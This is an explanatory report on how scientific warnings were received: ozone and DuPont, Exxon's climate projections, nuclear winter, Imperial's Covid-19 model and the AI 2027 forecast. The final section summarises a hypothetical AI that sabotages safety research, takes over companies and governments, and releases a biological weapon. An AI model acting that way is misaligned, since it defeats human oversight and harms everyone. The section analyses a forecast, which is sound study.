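DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. From 1974 it and other companies put $3–5 million into academic research, Maxwell and Briscoe report, while asking Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans, and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced plans to freeze CFC production, and DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against further rules.

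The Academy's estimates then moved in the industry's favour. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) is the source for the first two figures below, and NJIT is the source for the others.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The forecasts of ozone loss changed largely because chemists kept revising the reaction rates. The Academy's 1982 report predicted 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer for every 1% of ozone lost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Across that range, lowering the forecast loss from 16.5% to 3% reduces the expected number of extra cases by about four fifths.

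Support for new rules fell as estimates of ozone depletion fell. The Reagan administration had little interest in regulating, and DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes. DuPont later gave an explanation that was defensible on the evidence available in 1982. It said it had expected any depletion to be gradual, which left time for research, and that total CFC production wasn't growing.

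ExxonMobil has no such defence for what it said about climate twenty years later. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 usable temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16 projections, usually with academic partners.

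Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if its trend was statistically consistent with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the company's projections passed, depending on the measure and on how the researchers grouped them. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, against 0.19°C in independent models of the period. Projections with wide error bars pass this test more easily, but a separate skill score gave a similar result. The company's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%, on a scale where 100% is perfect and zero is no better than assuming no change.

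In public, Exxon claimed to know much less. An internal memo from 1988 had proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the science could not support reasonable predictions, and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent".

Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. Others can check their numbers, and the contrast with the company's public statements is hard to dismiss. But five of the twelve documents were published papers, so the company's knowledge was less secret than campaigners sometimes imply. The researchers also did not try to measure whether the company's statements changed anyone's mind.

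Exxon also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby that oil, coal and car companies formed in 1989. The coalition argued publicly that the science was too uncertain to justify limits on emissions, and it campaigned against a binding treaty. In 1995 its technical advisers wrote in a draft that the contrarian theories were not convincing arguments against the standard account of warming. The coalition cut that passage from the final version. BP, Shell and Ford left in the late 1990s, and the coalition dissolved in 2002.

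### The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position

In May 1985 a British team led by Joe Farman reported that 40% of the ozone over Antarctica had disappeared in the southern spring of 1984. The loss was so unexpected that the team at first suspected its instruments. Models had projected a slow thinning over many decades and missed the hole because they left out reactions on particles, the same omission Molina and Rowland had acknowledged in 1974. In the polar winter, chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of icy clouds, and when sunlight returns the chlorine destroys ozone quickly.

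The ozone hole revived public attention and, with it, the support for regulation that falling estimates of ozone loss had weakened. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger "even if it was not a scientific one", because scientists still disagreed about its cause. By 1986 EPA officials argued that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reassessed the science. Demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol market, and CFC production was growing again. With continued growth, nearly every scenario they ran showed significant ozone loss. DuPont had argued for waiting partly because production was flat, so this result undercut its own case. Of all the ozone modelling, this probably had the most direct effect on policy. Management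 accepted that production should not rise further, and in September the company endorsed international limits.

DuPont also had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs. The aerosol ban had left US producers with spare capacity, and CFC prices hadn't risen in real terms for over a decade. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could make them. No customer would pay that while CFCs were freely available, so only a government limit could create a market for substitutes. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors and might prevent a harsher American law.

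DuPont always maintained that it had followed the science. One of its executives told Congress that nobody mentioned money during the week in 1988 when the company decided to stop making CFCs altogether. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the important decision came in 1986, when managers understood the commercial side well. The scientific evidence did change, but DuPont would have had much more reason to dispute it if CFCs had still been a good business.

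The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none in March 1988. That month an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether and said the treaty's 50% cut was inadequate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a fund to help developing countries.

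Doubt about ozone depletion persisted after the treaty. *The Hole Story* (1992), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, complained that the predictions had "fluctuated wildly", which was true. In 1995 the Republican congressman Tom DeLay introduced a bill to repeal the phase-out. The bill did not pass. By then the large producers had invested in substitutes and had no reason to support it.

### How the party gap on climate opened

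Negotiators hoped that the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 would do for climate what the Montreal Protocol had done for ozone. Five months before they finished it, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. No senator had voted against the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

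Neither party, then, was willing to pay for binding limits in 1997, and their voters held similar views on the science. Since that year the polling company Gallup has asked Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun. In the late 1990s about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said yes. By 2008 roughly 40% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did, and in 2018 the figures were 34% and 82%. Republican belief fell, but Democratic belief rose by more, so Republicans turning against the warning explains only part of the gap.

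Votes in Congress also divided along party lines. In 2009 eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap carbon emissions, which died in the Senate. In 2022 no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy.

### Testing the usual explanations

The EPA's plan to freeze CFC production failed in 1980, so a condition that held equally in 1980 and 1987 can't by itself explain the 1987 treaty.

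In 1988, CFCs were broadly easier to replace than fossil fuels, but that doesn't fully explain why the two warnings had different results. DuPont had identified CFC replacements by the late 1970s and shelved them because nobody would buy them. Regulation helped create the market for substitutes at least as much as it depended on them. Once electronics companies saw a ban coming, they even found water-based cleaning methods that DuPont hadn't planned for. Solar power and batteries have since become cheap, yet the American parties are further apart on climate than ever.

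The number of producers also differed. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the CFC business, and even a broad joint study of alternatives in 1989 had only fifteen sponsors, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. Having so few companies makes a treaty easier to negotiate, but it also makes a campaign against a treaty easier to organize, and the same companies had mounted such a campaign in 1980. The change in DuPont's interests mattered more than the small number of its competitors.

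Cost is a stronger explanation. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator. If they made up 1% of it, to take a hypothetical figure, a tenfold increase in the price of the gas would add only 9%. The EPA estimated in 1987 that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits over a hundred times larger, mostly from avoided skin cancer. Limits on carbon affect the price of energy, and Maxwell and Briscoe expected the costs to fall heavily on particular industries. This helps explain the 95–0 vote but not a party gap, because Republicans and Democrats pay the same price for petrol. They may differ, though, in how much they dislike the remedy, and people who dislike a remedy are more likely to doubt the problem, a tendency psychologists call solution aversion.

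Visible damage explains the timing of the Montreal Protocol well, since talks had still produced no controls two months before Farman's paper. Yet Americans gave up CFC sprays when measurements showed no ozone loss, and the ozone hole appeared over a continent with no permanent population. Climate damage has become much easier to see since 1988, but the party gap has widened. In June, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) projected another record hot year in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*.

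The remaining explanation is organised doubt, which Supran and colleagues favour. But CFC producers also ran a well-funded campaign and still lost the aerosol market, and Gallup found almost no party gap on climate nine years after the Global Climate Coalition began its work. The best defence of the explanation is that doubt spread slowly, through think tanks and politicians. In 2004 the Cato Institute, which received money from ExxonMobil, was publishing arguments against climate science, and Republican senators were repeating similar ones. Voters who took their cues from these sources would have shifted only later. The timing of the polls is compatible with this, but it fits equally well with Republicans reacting to Kyoto and to Al Gore, its best-known Democratic supporter.

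Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs, are a closer comparison because they don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how DuPont backed a phase-out of these as well. One of its managers explained that the industry makes its money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve a treaty amendment to cut HFCs, with Republicans among the 69. A month earlier, every Republican senator had opposed the Inflation Reduction Act. Producers who stood to gain had again helped to win votes from both parties, this time for a climate measure. Few voters had heard of HFCs, which probably also helped.

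### US climate policy in 2026

The United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 successor to Kyoto, for the second time in January 2026. The same month President Donald Trump ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention that Bush had signed. On February 12 the EPA repealed its 2009 "endangerment finding", the formal judgement that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. It also repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which depended on that finding (Mondaq, *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*).

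The EPA based the repeal mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set vehicle standards because of global climate change, so it did not need to refute any projection. The party's opposition had gone further than that of the oil industry, which had once encouraged it. *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the American Petroleum Institute and other major groups had not fought for the repeal because they feared a patchwork of state laws and many lawsuits.

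The dispute has also affected a reference work for judges, which lost its chapter on climate science after 27 Republican attorneys general objected, according to RealClimate.

Seventeen health and environmental groups and 24 states have sued over the repeal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) calls the agency's arguments weak, although its author once made the same arguments in a brief for the Cato Institute. The Supreme Court rejected them in 2007, but all five justices in that majority have since left, while three of the four dissenters remain. In mid-August the appeals court still had no timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a climate-sceptic blog post complaining about the delay. If the EPA wins in the Supreme Court, only Congress could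 restore its power to regulate greenhouse gases.

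## How were the nuclear winter and Covid-19 models received?

In the autumn of 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that smoke from a nuclear war could block out the sun and freeze much of the northern hemisphere. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London calculated that an uncontrolled Covid-19 epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Both warnings reached heads of government quickly, and critics soon attacked the models behind them.

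People turned against these warnings more because they disliked the policies associated with them than because the numbers were revised. More than a year before the best-known milder results appeared, the Pentagon concluded that nuclear winter required no change of strategy. Imperial's main Covid-19 estimate hardly changed, but attacks on it grew as the lockdown continued. Governments acted on the Covid-19 warning but not on the nuclear winter one, largely because hospitals were already filling up.

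### From burning cities to a colder climate

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could darken the sky at noon. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then added burning cities and worked out how far temperatures would fall. Their calculation started with the amount of soot:

soot left in the air = fuel burned × share that becomes soot × share that escapes the rain.

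Their baseline war used 5,000 megatons of explosives and produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Roughly half the smoke came from cities and suburbs and a third from wildfires. About 5% went straight into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. Sunlight heats dark smoke, which makes it rise further.

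The smoke then spreads around the hemisphere and absorbs sunlight. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. At τ = 3, 5% gets through, compared with 22% if there is half as much smoke. An ordinary error in estimating fuel or soot can therefore greatly change the result. In the baseline war, land temperatures in the northern hemisphere fell to about −23°C.

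The one-dimensional 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds, coasts or seasons. In reality, oceans hold a great deal of heat, winds carry some of it inland, and smoke gathers in patches with gaps between them. Turco's team knew this and reduced its estimate of the cooling by about 30% to allow for the oceans. Critics also complained that the model left out feedbacks and treated rain crudely. These objections were sound, and answering them required a three-dimensional model.

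### Publicity before publication

Sagan (1983) described the nuclear winter findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, at the end of October. The scientific paper did not come out in *Science* until December 23, as Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) pointed out. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan (1983) called for cutting nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size, citing a paper still in press. He also hired a public relations firm, toured campuses and joined a television discussion after *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war. The historian Knoblauch (2014) estimates that the discussion alone reached tens of millions of Americans.

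*The Limits to Growth* had also reached the public before specialists could check it, but they waited two years for its full technical report, compared with less than two months for the nuclear winter paper. Sagan's policy proposal probably hurt the paper's reception more than the timing did. He already opposed the arms race, so opponents could present the science as a pretext. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of nuclear weapons, called him a "propagandizer".

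The proposal also relied on one of the weakest numbers, Sagan's threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads for nuclear winter. The cooling depends much more on what burns than on how many weapons explode. According to *Climate and Smoke*, a later review by Turco, Toon and colleagues, about 100 megatons aimed at city centres, or 1% of the superpowers' arsenals, could ignite up to half of the fuel in their cities. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) adds that a country with fewer weapons might keep the ones aimed at cities until last. Large cuts in warheads might then reduce the cooling very little.

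### Washington and Moscow

Congress held several hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the Pentagon to study it. In March 1985 the Pentagon reported that the possible effects on the climate "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war, and said American deterrence was already preventing it. President Reagan, who called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", used it to argue for his missile defence programme.

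Officials studied the danger of nuclear winter but did not change their plans. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* described a finding that American planners did not consider how much smoke a target would produce. In 1988 an interagency study projected "severe disruption" of food production, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2022).

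The Soviet government announced that nuclear winter was adequately proved. Leon Gouré, an American political scientist, told Congress in 1984 that the only conclusion Soviet sources drew from the theory was that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no sign that the theory had changed Soviet military doctrine or civil defence. American intelligence agencies admitted in the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. When the dissident Vladimir Brodsky publicised the danger in Moscow, the authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism".

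Historians disagree about whether the nuclear winter warning helped to end the arms race. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that the warning influenced debate in both the United States and the Soviet Union, and Knoblauch thinks it may have given Mikhail Gorbachev another reason to cut military spending. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that it changed either government's arms policy. The large cuts that followed had other obvious causes, including Soviet economic troubles.

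### The milder results of 1986

Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, reported results from a three-dimensional model in which winds carried ocean heat over the land and rain removed more of the smoke. Summer temperatures in the middle latitudes fell by roughly 10–15°C for some weeks, with much less cooling if the war happened in winter. They thought the result resembled autumn more than winter, and gave the original apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability". They still expected failed harvests and famine in countries that took no part in the war.

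The revision of the nuclear winter forecast disproved the claim that a war would probably freeze the continents in summer and threaten human extinction. A nuclear war would still not be safe for bystanders, because a drop of 10°C in July would ruin most grain crops. Opponents mostly repeated only the first point. Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead, along with the energy crisis and the "Population Bomb", in a November *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*.

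In 1990 the original team, Turco and colleagues, reviewed the evidence. Three-dimensional models now gave average summer cooling of 10–20°C in the northern middle latitudes, which they compared with the 10–25°C they had projected in 1983 after allowing for the oceans. They had also revised most of their inputs. They had cut some estimates of fuel, such as timber in buildings, by half or more, but had raised the share of fuel that became soot five- or sixfold. They now expected rain to remove 10–25% of the soot immediately, down from 25–50%.

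Turco and colleagues concluded that these changes largely offset each other and that the basic physics had held up. The *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back". Both accounts were defensible because cooling of 10–20°C is close to the 1983 averages but far below the drop of about 35°C in continental interiors that had made the theory famous.

In 1985, the Pentagon refused to change its nuclear strategy. The frightening estimates had not yet been revised, so the revision could not have caused that refusal. Scouras and colleagues attribute the later loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, and also to the lack of a practical policy and the mixing of science and politics. They think doubts about the science gave officials a convenient reason to set aside a warning whose remedy they disliked.

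### The Kuwait oil fires

Sagan soon gave his critics a much clearer example of a failed prediction. In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, he discussed on television what would happen if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. He compared the effects to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which caused a "year without a summer", and said that harvests might fail in South Asia and perhaps across much of the northern hemisphere.

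Iraqi troops started more than 600 fires, and the smoke had severe local effects. Zimmer (1992) reported in *Discover* that temperatures in Kuwait were at times about 11°C below normal. But the Asian monsoon did not fail, and most of the smoke rose only about 3 km. The smoke was half as dark as expected, so the sun heated it less. It also mixed with water, so rain probably removed it faster. Firefighters put out the last fire in November, much sooner than some had feared.

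*Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* describes forecasts by other modellers, at the British Meteorological Office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who expected strong local cooling but little effect on global temperatures. Their climate models had given a reasonable answer, so the failure came from Sagan's group and its assumptions.

The Kuwait oil fires tested only part of the nuclear winter theory. They produced less than 1% of the smoke that Turco's team expected from a nuclear war, and scattered oil wells don't burn like a city in a firestorm. Turco afterwards called comparisons with nuclear winter irrelevant. But Sagan had written in a newspaper editorial that the smoke might demonstrate the theory, according to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992). It was therefore fair for his critics to use the result. The fires also showed that assumptions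 about how high smoke rises, when based on small test fires, could be badly wrong. Sagan later admitted in a book that little smoke had reached the stratosphere.

### Nuclear winter in modern climate models

In 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues revived the subject by modelling a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each suffered 50 explosions the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the model, average global temperatures fell by 1.25°C and rainfall by 10%, and the effects lasted about a decade. A simulation of a large American–Russian war produced cooling of 7–8°C that also lasted for years, much longer than the early models had suggested.

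Researchers at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, disagreed in 2018. When they simulated the fires, only 0.20–0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 km, and the effect on global temperature was negligible. When they put the full 5 million tonnes into the stratosphere, near-surface temperatures fell by as much as 2°C, so the two groups disagreed much less about climate than about fire. Los Alamos had based its fuel estimate on an American suburb, and Robock's group replied that dense South Asian cities contain more to burn and could produce firestorms. A 2020 Livermore study found stronger cooling than Los Alamos but a faster recovery than Robock's group.

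Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025. The committee ran no models and did not estimate how much any war would change temperatures. It found large uncertainties at every step, especially in how cities burn, and said they accumulate from one step to the next. It also criticised earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half was more likely. It mainly recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do.

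Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists have divided according to their employers. Those at universities generally expect severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories emphasise the doubts. The pattern is real, though Livermore's 2020 result fits it poorly. But knowing who employs a scientist doesn't tell us how much soot a burning city produces. The strongest criticism of the 1983 paper is that nobody knows how much soot would reach the stratosphere, and after forty years no one has fully answered it.

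### How Imperial reached 510,000 deaths

Imperial College London published *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9, on March 16, 2020. Neil Ferguson's team adapted a simulation he had written for influenza. It had an artificial population with realistic ages, households, schools and workplaces, and the virus spread between people who met there or in the wider community.

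The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. A textbook formula gives a rough idea of what follows. If each case starts by infecting R others and nobody changes behaviour, the share z of the population that eventually catches the virus satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

For R = 2.4 this gives 88% of people infected. Imperial's simulation gave 81%, because people in it mostly met the same limited circle. Britain (without Northern Ireland) had about 65 million people. If 81% were infected and 0.9% of those died, there would be about 475,000 deaths. The full simulation, which treated age in more detail, gave 510,000 (Imperial College London, 2020). The American figure of 2.2 million came from the same method. Neither figure included extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

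The results for milder measures mattered more for policy. In the simulation, isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting the elderly roughly halved deaths, but still left about 250,000 dead in Britain and far more patients than intensive care could take. Only much stricter distancing by the whole population, probably with school closures, kept deaths in the tens of thousands, and those rules had to stay in force for at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

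Ferguson's team had only just reached this conclusion, after data from Italian and British hospitals led it to double the demand for intensive care assumed in earlier plans. Events in Lombardy therefore influenced the warning through the model's estimates as well as through television coverage.

### Use by both governments

On the day Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, asked people to avoid unnecessary contact. He ordered a lockdown a week later. A British government page for the report confirms that it informed policy in Britain and other countries. It was not the only influence, since other modelling groups were advising ministers too and Italy had locked down on March 9, before the report was published.

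The White House also issued distancing guidelines on March 16, and its coronavirus coordinator, Deborah Birx, said that British modelling had influenced them. Two weeks later, officials presented projections of 1.5 to 2.2 million deaths without countermeasures and 100,000 to 240,000 with them. The 2.2 million figure was meant to alarm the government into acting, but President Trump then repeatedly cited it as a measure of how many lives his policies had saved.

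### The attacks on the code and on Ferguson

Ferguson told Parliament on March 25 that, with the lockdown in place, British deaths might stay below 20,000. Critics, mostly American, wrongly accused him of cutting his forecast from 500,000. That figure assumed no countermeasures, and Report 9 already included much smaller figures for strict measures. Critics of James Hansen and *The Limits to Growth* had made the same mistake of ignoring a projection's conditions.

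The most damaging attacks came in May, six weeks into the lockdown. On May 5 Ferguson resigned as a government adviser after a newspaper revealed that a woman had visited him at home, in breach of the rules his work had justified. The lapse was serious, but it did not affect the model's calculations. Critics also revived his older estimates, including his team's 2002 estimate that between 50 and 50,000 people would die from eating beef infected with mad cow disease. Fewer than 200 people died in Britain, which is within that range, but most critics quoted only the upper figure.

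Programmers examined the code of Ferguson's Covid-19 model. Ferguson had described it as thousands of lines of undocumented C code, and his team released only a tidied version, in late April. Reviewers found that the program had few tests and could give different results from the same starting settings. Some concluded that the government should disregard everything based on it.

The complaints about secrecy and poor testing were sound, because a government should not rely on a program that outsiders can't inspect. But the evidence did not support the stronger claim that bugs had produced the alarming projections. The simulation used random events, so the team averaged many runs, and the differences between runs were small compared with the projected deaths. In June Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the released code and got results close to those in Report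 9. The formula above, with its 88% infected, also gives about 515,000 deaths without using the code.

Two later studies found more important weaknesses. A team at Edinburgh reran the simulation and reported in the *BMJ* in October 2020 that it matched Britain's first wave well if each case initially infected about 3.5 people, not the 2.4 Imperial had assumed. Imperial had therefore underestimated how fast the virus spread. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues found that 19 of the model's 940 inputs largely determined its results. Errors in those inputs could grow up to threefold in the output, and Report 9 had given readers little idea of this uncertainty.

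The main numbers barely moved, so changes in them can't explain why support for the restrictions fell. In the United States, a gap between the parties opened almost at once. In late March, according to the Pew Research Center, about half of Republicans and nearly 80% of Democrats saw the virus as a major threat to public health, and the gap had widened by July. In Britain, politicians turned against the restrictions more than voters did. YouGov found 93% support for the first lockdown and 85% for the third, in January 2021. But 34 Conservative MPs voted against the second lockdown in November 2020, and about a hundred voted against Covid passes a year later. They mostly objected to the cost and the loss of liberty. Report 9 had explicitly left out economic and ethical questions, so its findings could not be used to answer these objections.

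### How many deaths did the lockdowns prevent?

Report 9 became the best-known recent case of a self-defeating forecast, because governments acted on it and the 510,000 deaths it projected for an uncontrolled epidemic did not happen. The accuracy of that projection depends partly on the fatality rate, which researchers could later check. An antibody survey of more than 100,000 people, also run by Imperial, found that about 6% of adults in England had caught the virus by July 2020, far below the 81% projected for an uncontrolled epidemic. Comparing infections with deaths gave a fatality rate of 0.9%, the same as the team had assumed in March.

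It is much harder to say how much of that was due to government orders. In June 2020 Imperial researchers estimated that measures in 11 European countries had saved 3.1 million lives by May 4, including 470,000 in Britain, according to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020). They compared actual deaths with a simulated epidemic in which nobody changed behaviour. But Report 9 had called large spontaneous changes in behaviour "highly likely", so some of the 3.1 million would have been saved by people staying at home without being ordered to.

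Sweden, which never ordered people to stay at home, is the usual test case. Under Report 9's assumptions, an uncontrolled epidemic there would have killed about 75,000 people. Fewer than 6,000 had died by the end of August 2020. But Sweden did ban large gatherings and close some schools, and its death rate was roughly ten times Norway's. Voluntary caution clearly prevented many deaths, and stricter rules probably prevented more. The critics were right that 3.1 million is too high an estimate of the deaths prevented by lockdowns alone, but there is no agreed replacement.

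### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that a lockdown on March 16, 2020, instead of March 23 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1 (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). The Inquiry also thought that earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

The 23,000 came from a 2021 paper by Ferguson's colleagues at Imperial, which had estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the epidemic had been doubling every three or four days in mid-March. A week of unchecked growth would have roughly quadrupled infections, whereas the estimate implies only that deaths would have halved. The paper gave a range of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths with the earlier lockdown, so it could have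 saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. Their criticism of the wording was fair, because although the Inquiry's summary attributes the number to modelling, the passage they quoted from the full report states that an earlier lockdown "would have resulted in" the lower toll. The Inquiry would also have done better to use a second group's model, because Imperial had advised the ministers whose decisions the Inquiry was judging.

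A critic in UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed studies of how lockdowns affected mortality. Such studies usually compare countries or regions, but governments tended to lock down when deaths were already rising fast, so a simple comparison makes lockdowns look useless or even harmful. To correct for this, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the lockdown, which also requires a model.

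## How was the AI 2027 forecast received, and what happened when it was revised?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small California research nonprofit, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks, and in May the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had read it. In November its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030. Opponents took this as an admission that the warning had been baseless.

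Critics found errors in the model behind the 2027 date. But Kokotajlo was never confident of that date, and his estimate moved by only about two years. By August 2026, AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in the scenario, while most other forecasters had expected much less progress than occurred.

### The scenario and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, OpenBrain improves AI software 1.5 times as fast with its AI's help as it would with people alone. A year later, AI does nearly all the coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. AI takes over more of the research that improves AI, and by December 2027 it is superintelligent. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and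 government officials then votes on whether to slow down.

AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, an AI company continues developing its AI, which gradually takes over running companies and governments, builds factories full of robots, and releases a biological weapon once it no longer needs people. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which happens to work.

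Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, explained its two endings in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said the team wanted to show what success might look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem too certain. They also tried to write a happier ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't write one that seemed realistic.

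The authors tried to get the broad course of events right but knew that many of the details were unlikely. Lifland, a co-author, recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also puts the chance of the scenario's best-known event, a hostile AI killing everyone, below 50% even if AI does take over, because keeping some people alive would take so few of its resources.

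### How the timelines model worked

Kokotajlo's 2027 date came before the model. It had been his median estimate for human-level AI since December 2022, and the team began drafting the story in early 2024, more than a year before METR published its trend in time horizons. Lifland told AXRP that the published models of timelines and takeoff mainly explained the team's reasoning. The model still gave the story authority. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, suspected that AI 2027 spread because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous.

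The timelines model estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's trend. It used the horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 15 minutes at the start, and assumed that this would first double in 4.5 months. In one version every doubling took 4.5 months. In another, which the forecasters considered about equally likely, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In that version the time needed for n doublings is

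4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months.

The forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with Lifland, chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, the two versions give these results:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
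| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Raising the required time horizon from six weeks to ten years adds more than two years to the forecast in the first version, but only eight months in the second, accelerating version. As the required horizon grows, the accelerating version's forecast approaches 45 months but never exceeds it, so this version reaches an infinite horizon in under four years from any starting point. Peter Johnson, another critic, joked that it would still predict human-level AI within a few years if it started from a sloth with an abacus.

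AI 2027 gave two main reasons to expect acceleration. An AI that was better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon should eventually become infinite. Long tasks also rely mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-year task may need little more skill to do a two-year task. The critic titotal objected that there are far fewer examples of year-long projects to train AI on, and that neither argument supports a figure of exactly 10%. The second objection is hard to answer because the model treated that figure as certain, although the result depended heavily on it.

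In a more general test, the same critique compared two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The data were not enough to choose between them, so the forecasters had to rely on their own judgement.

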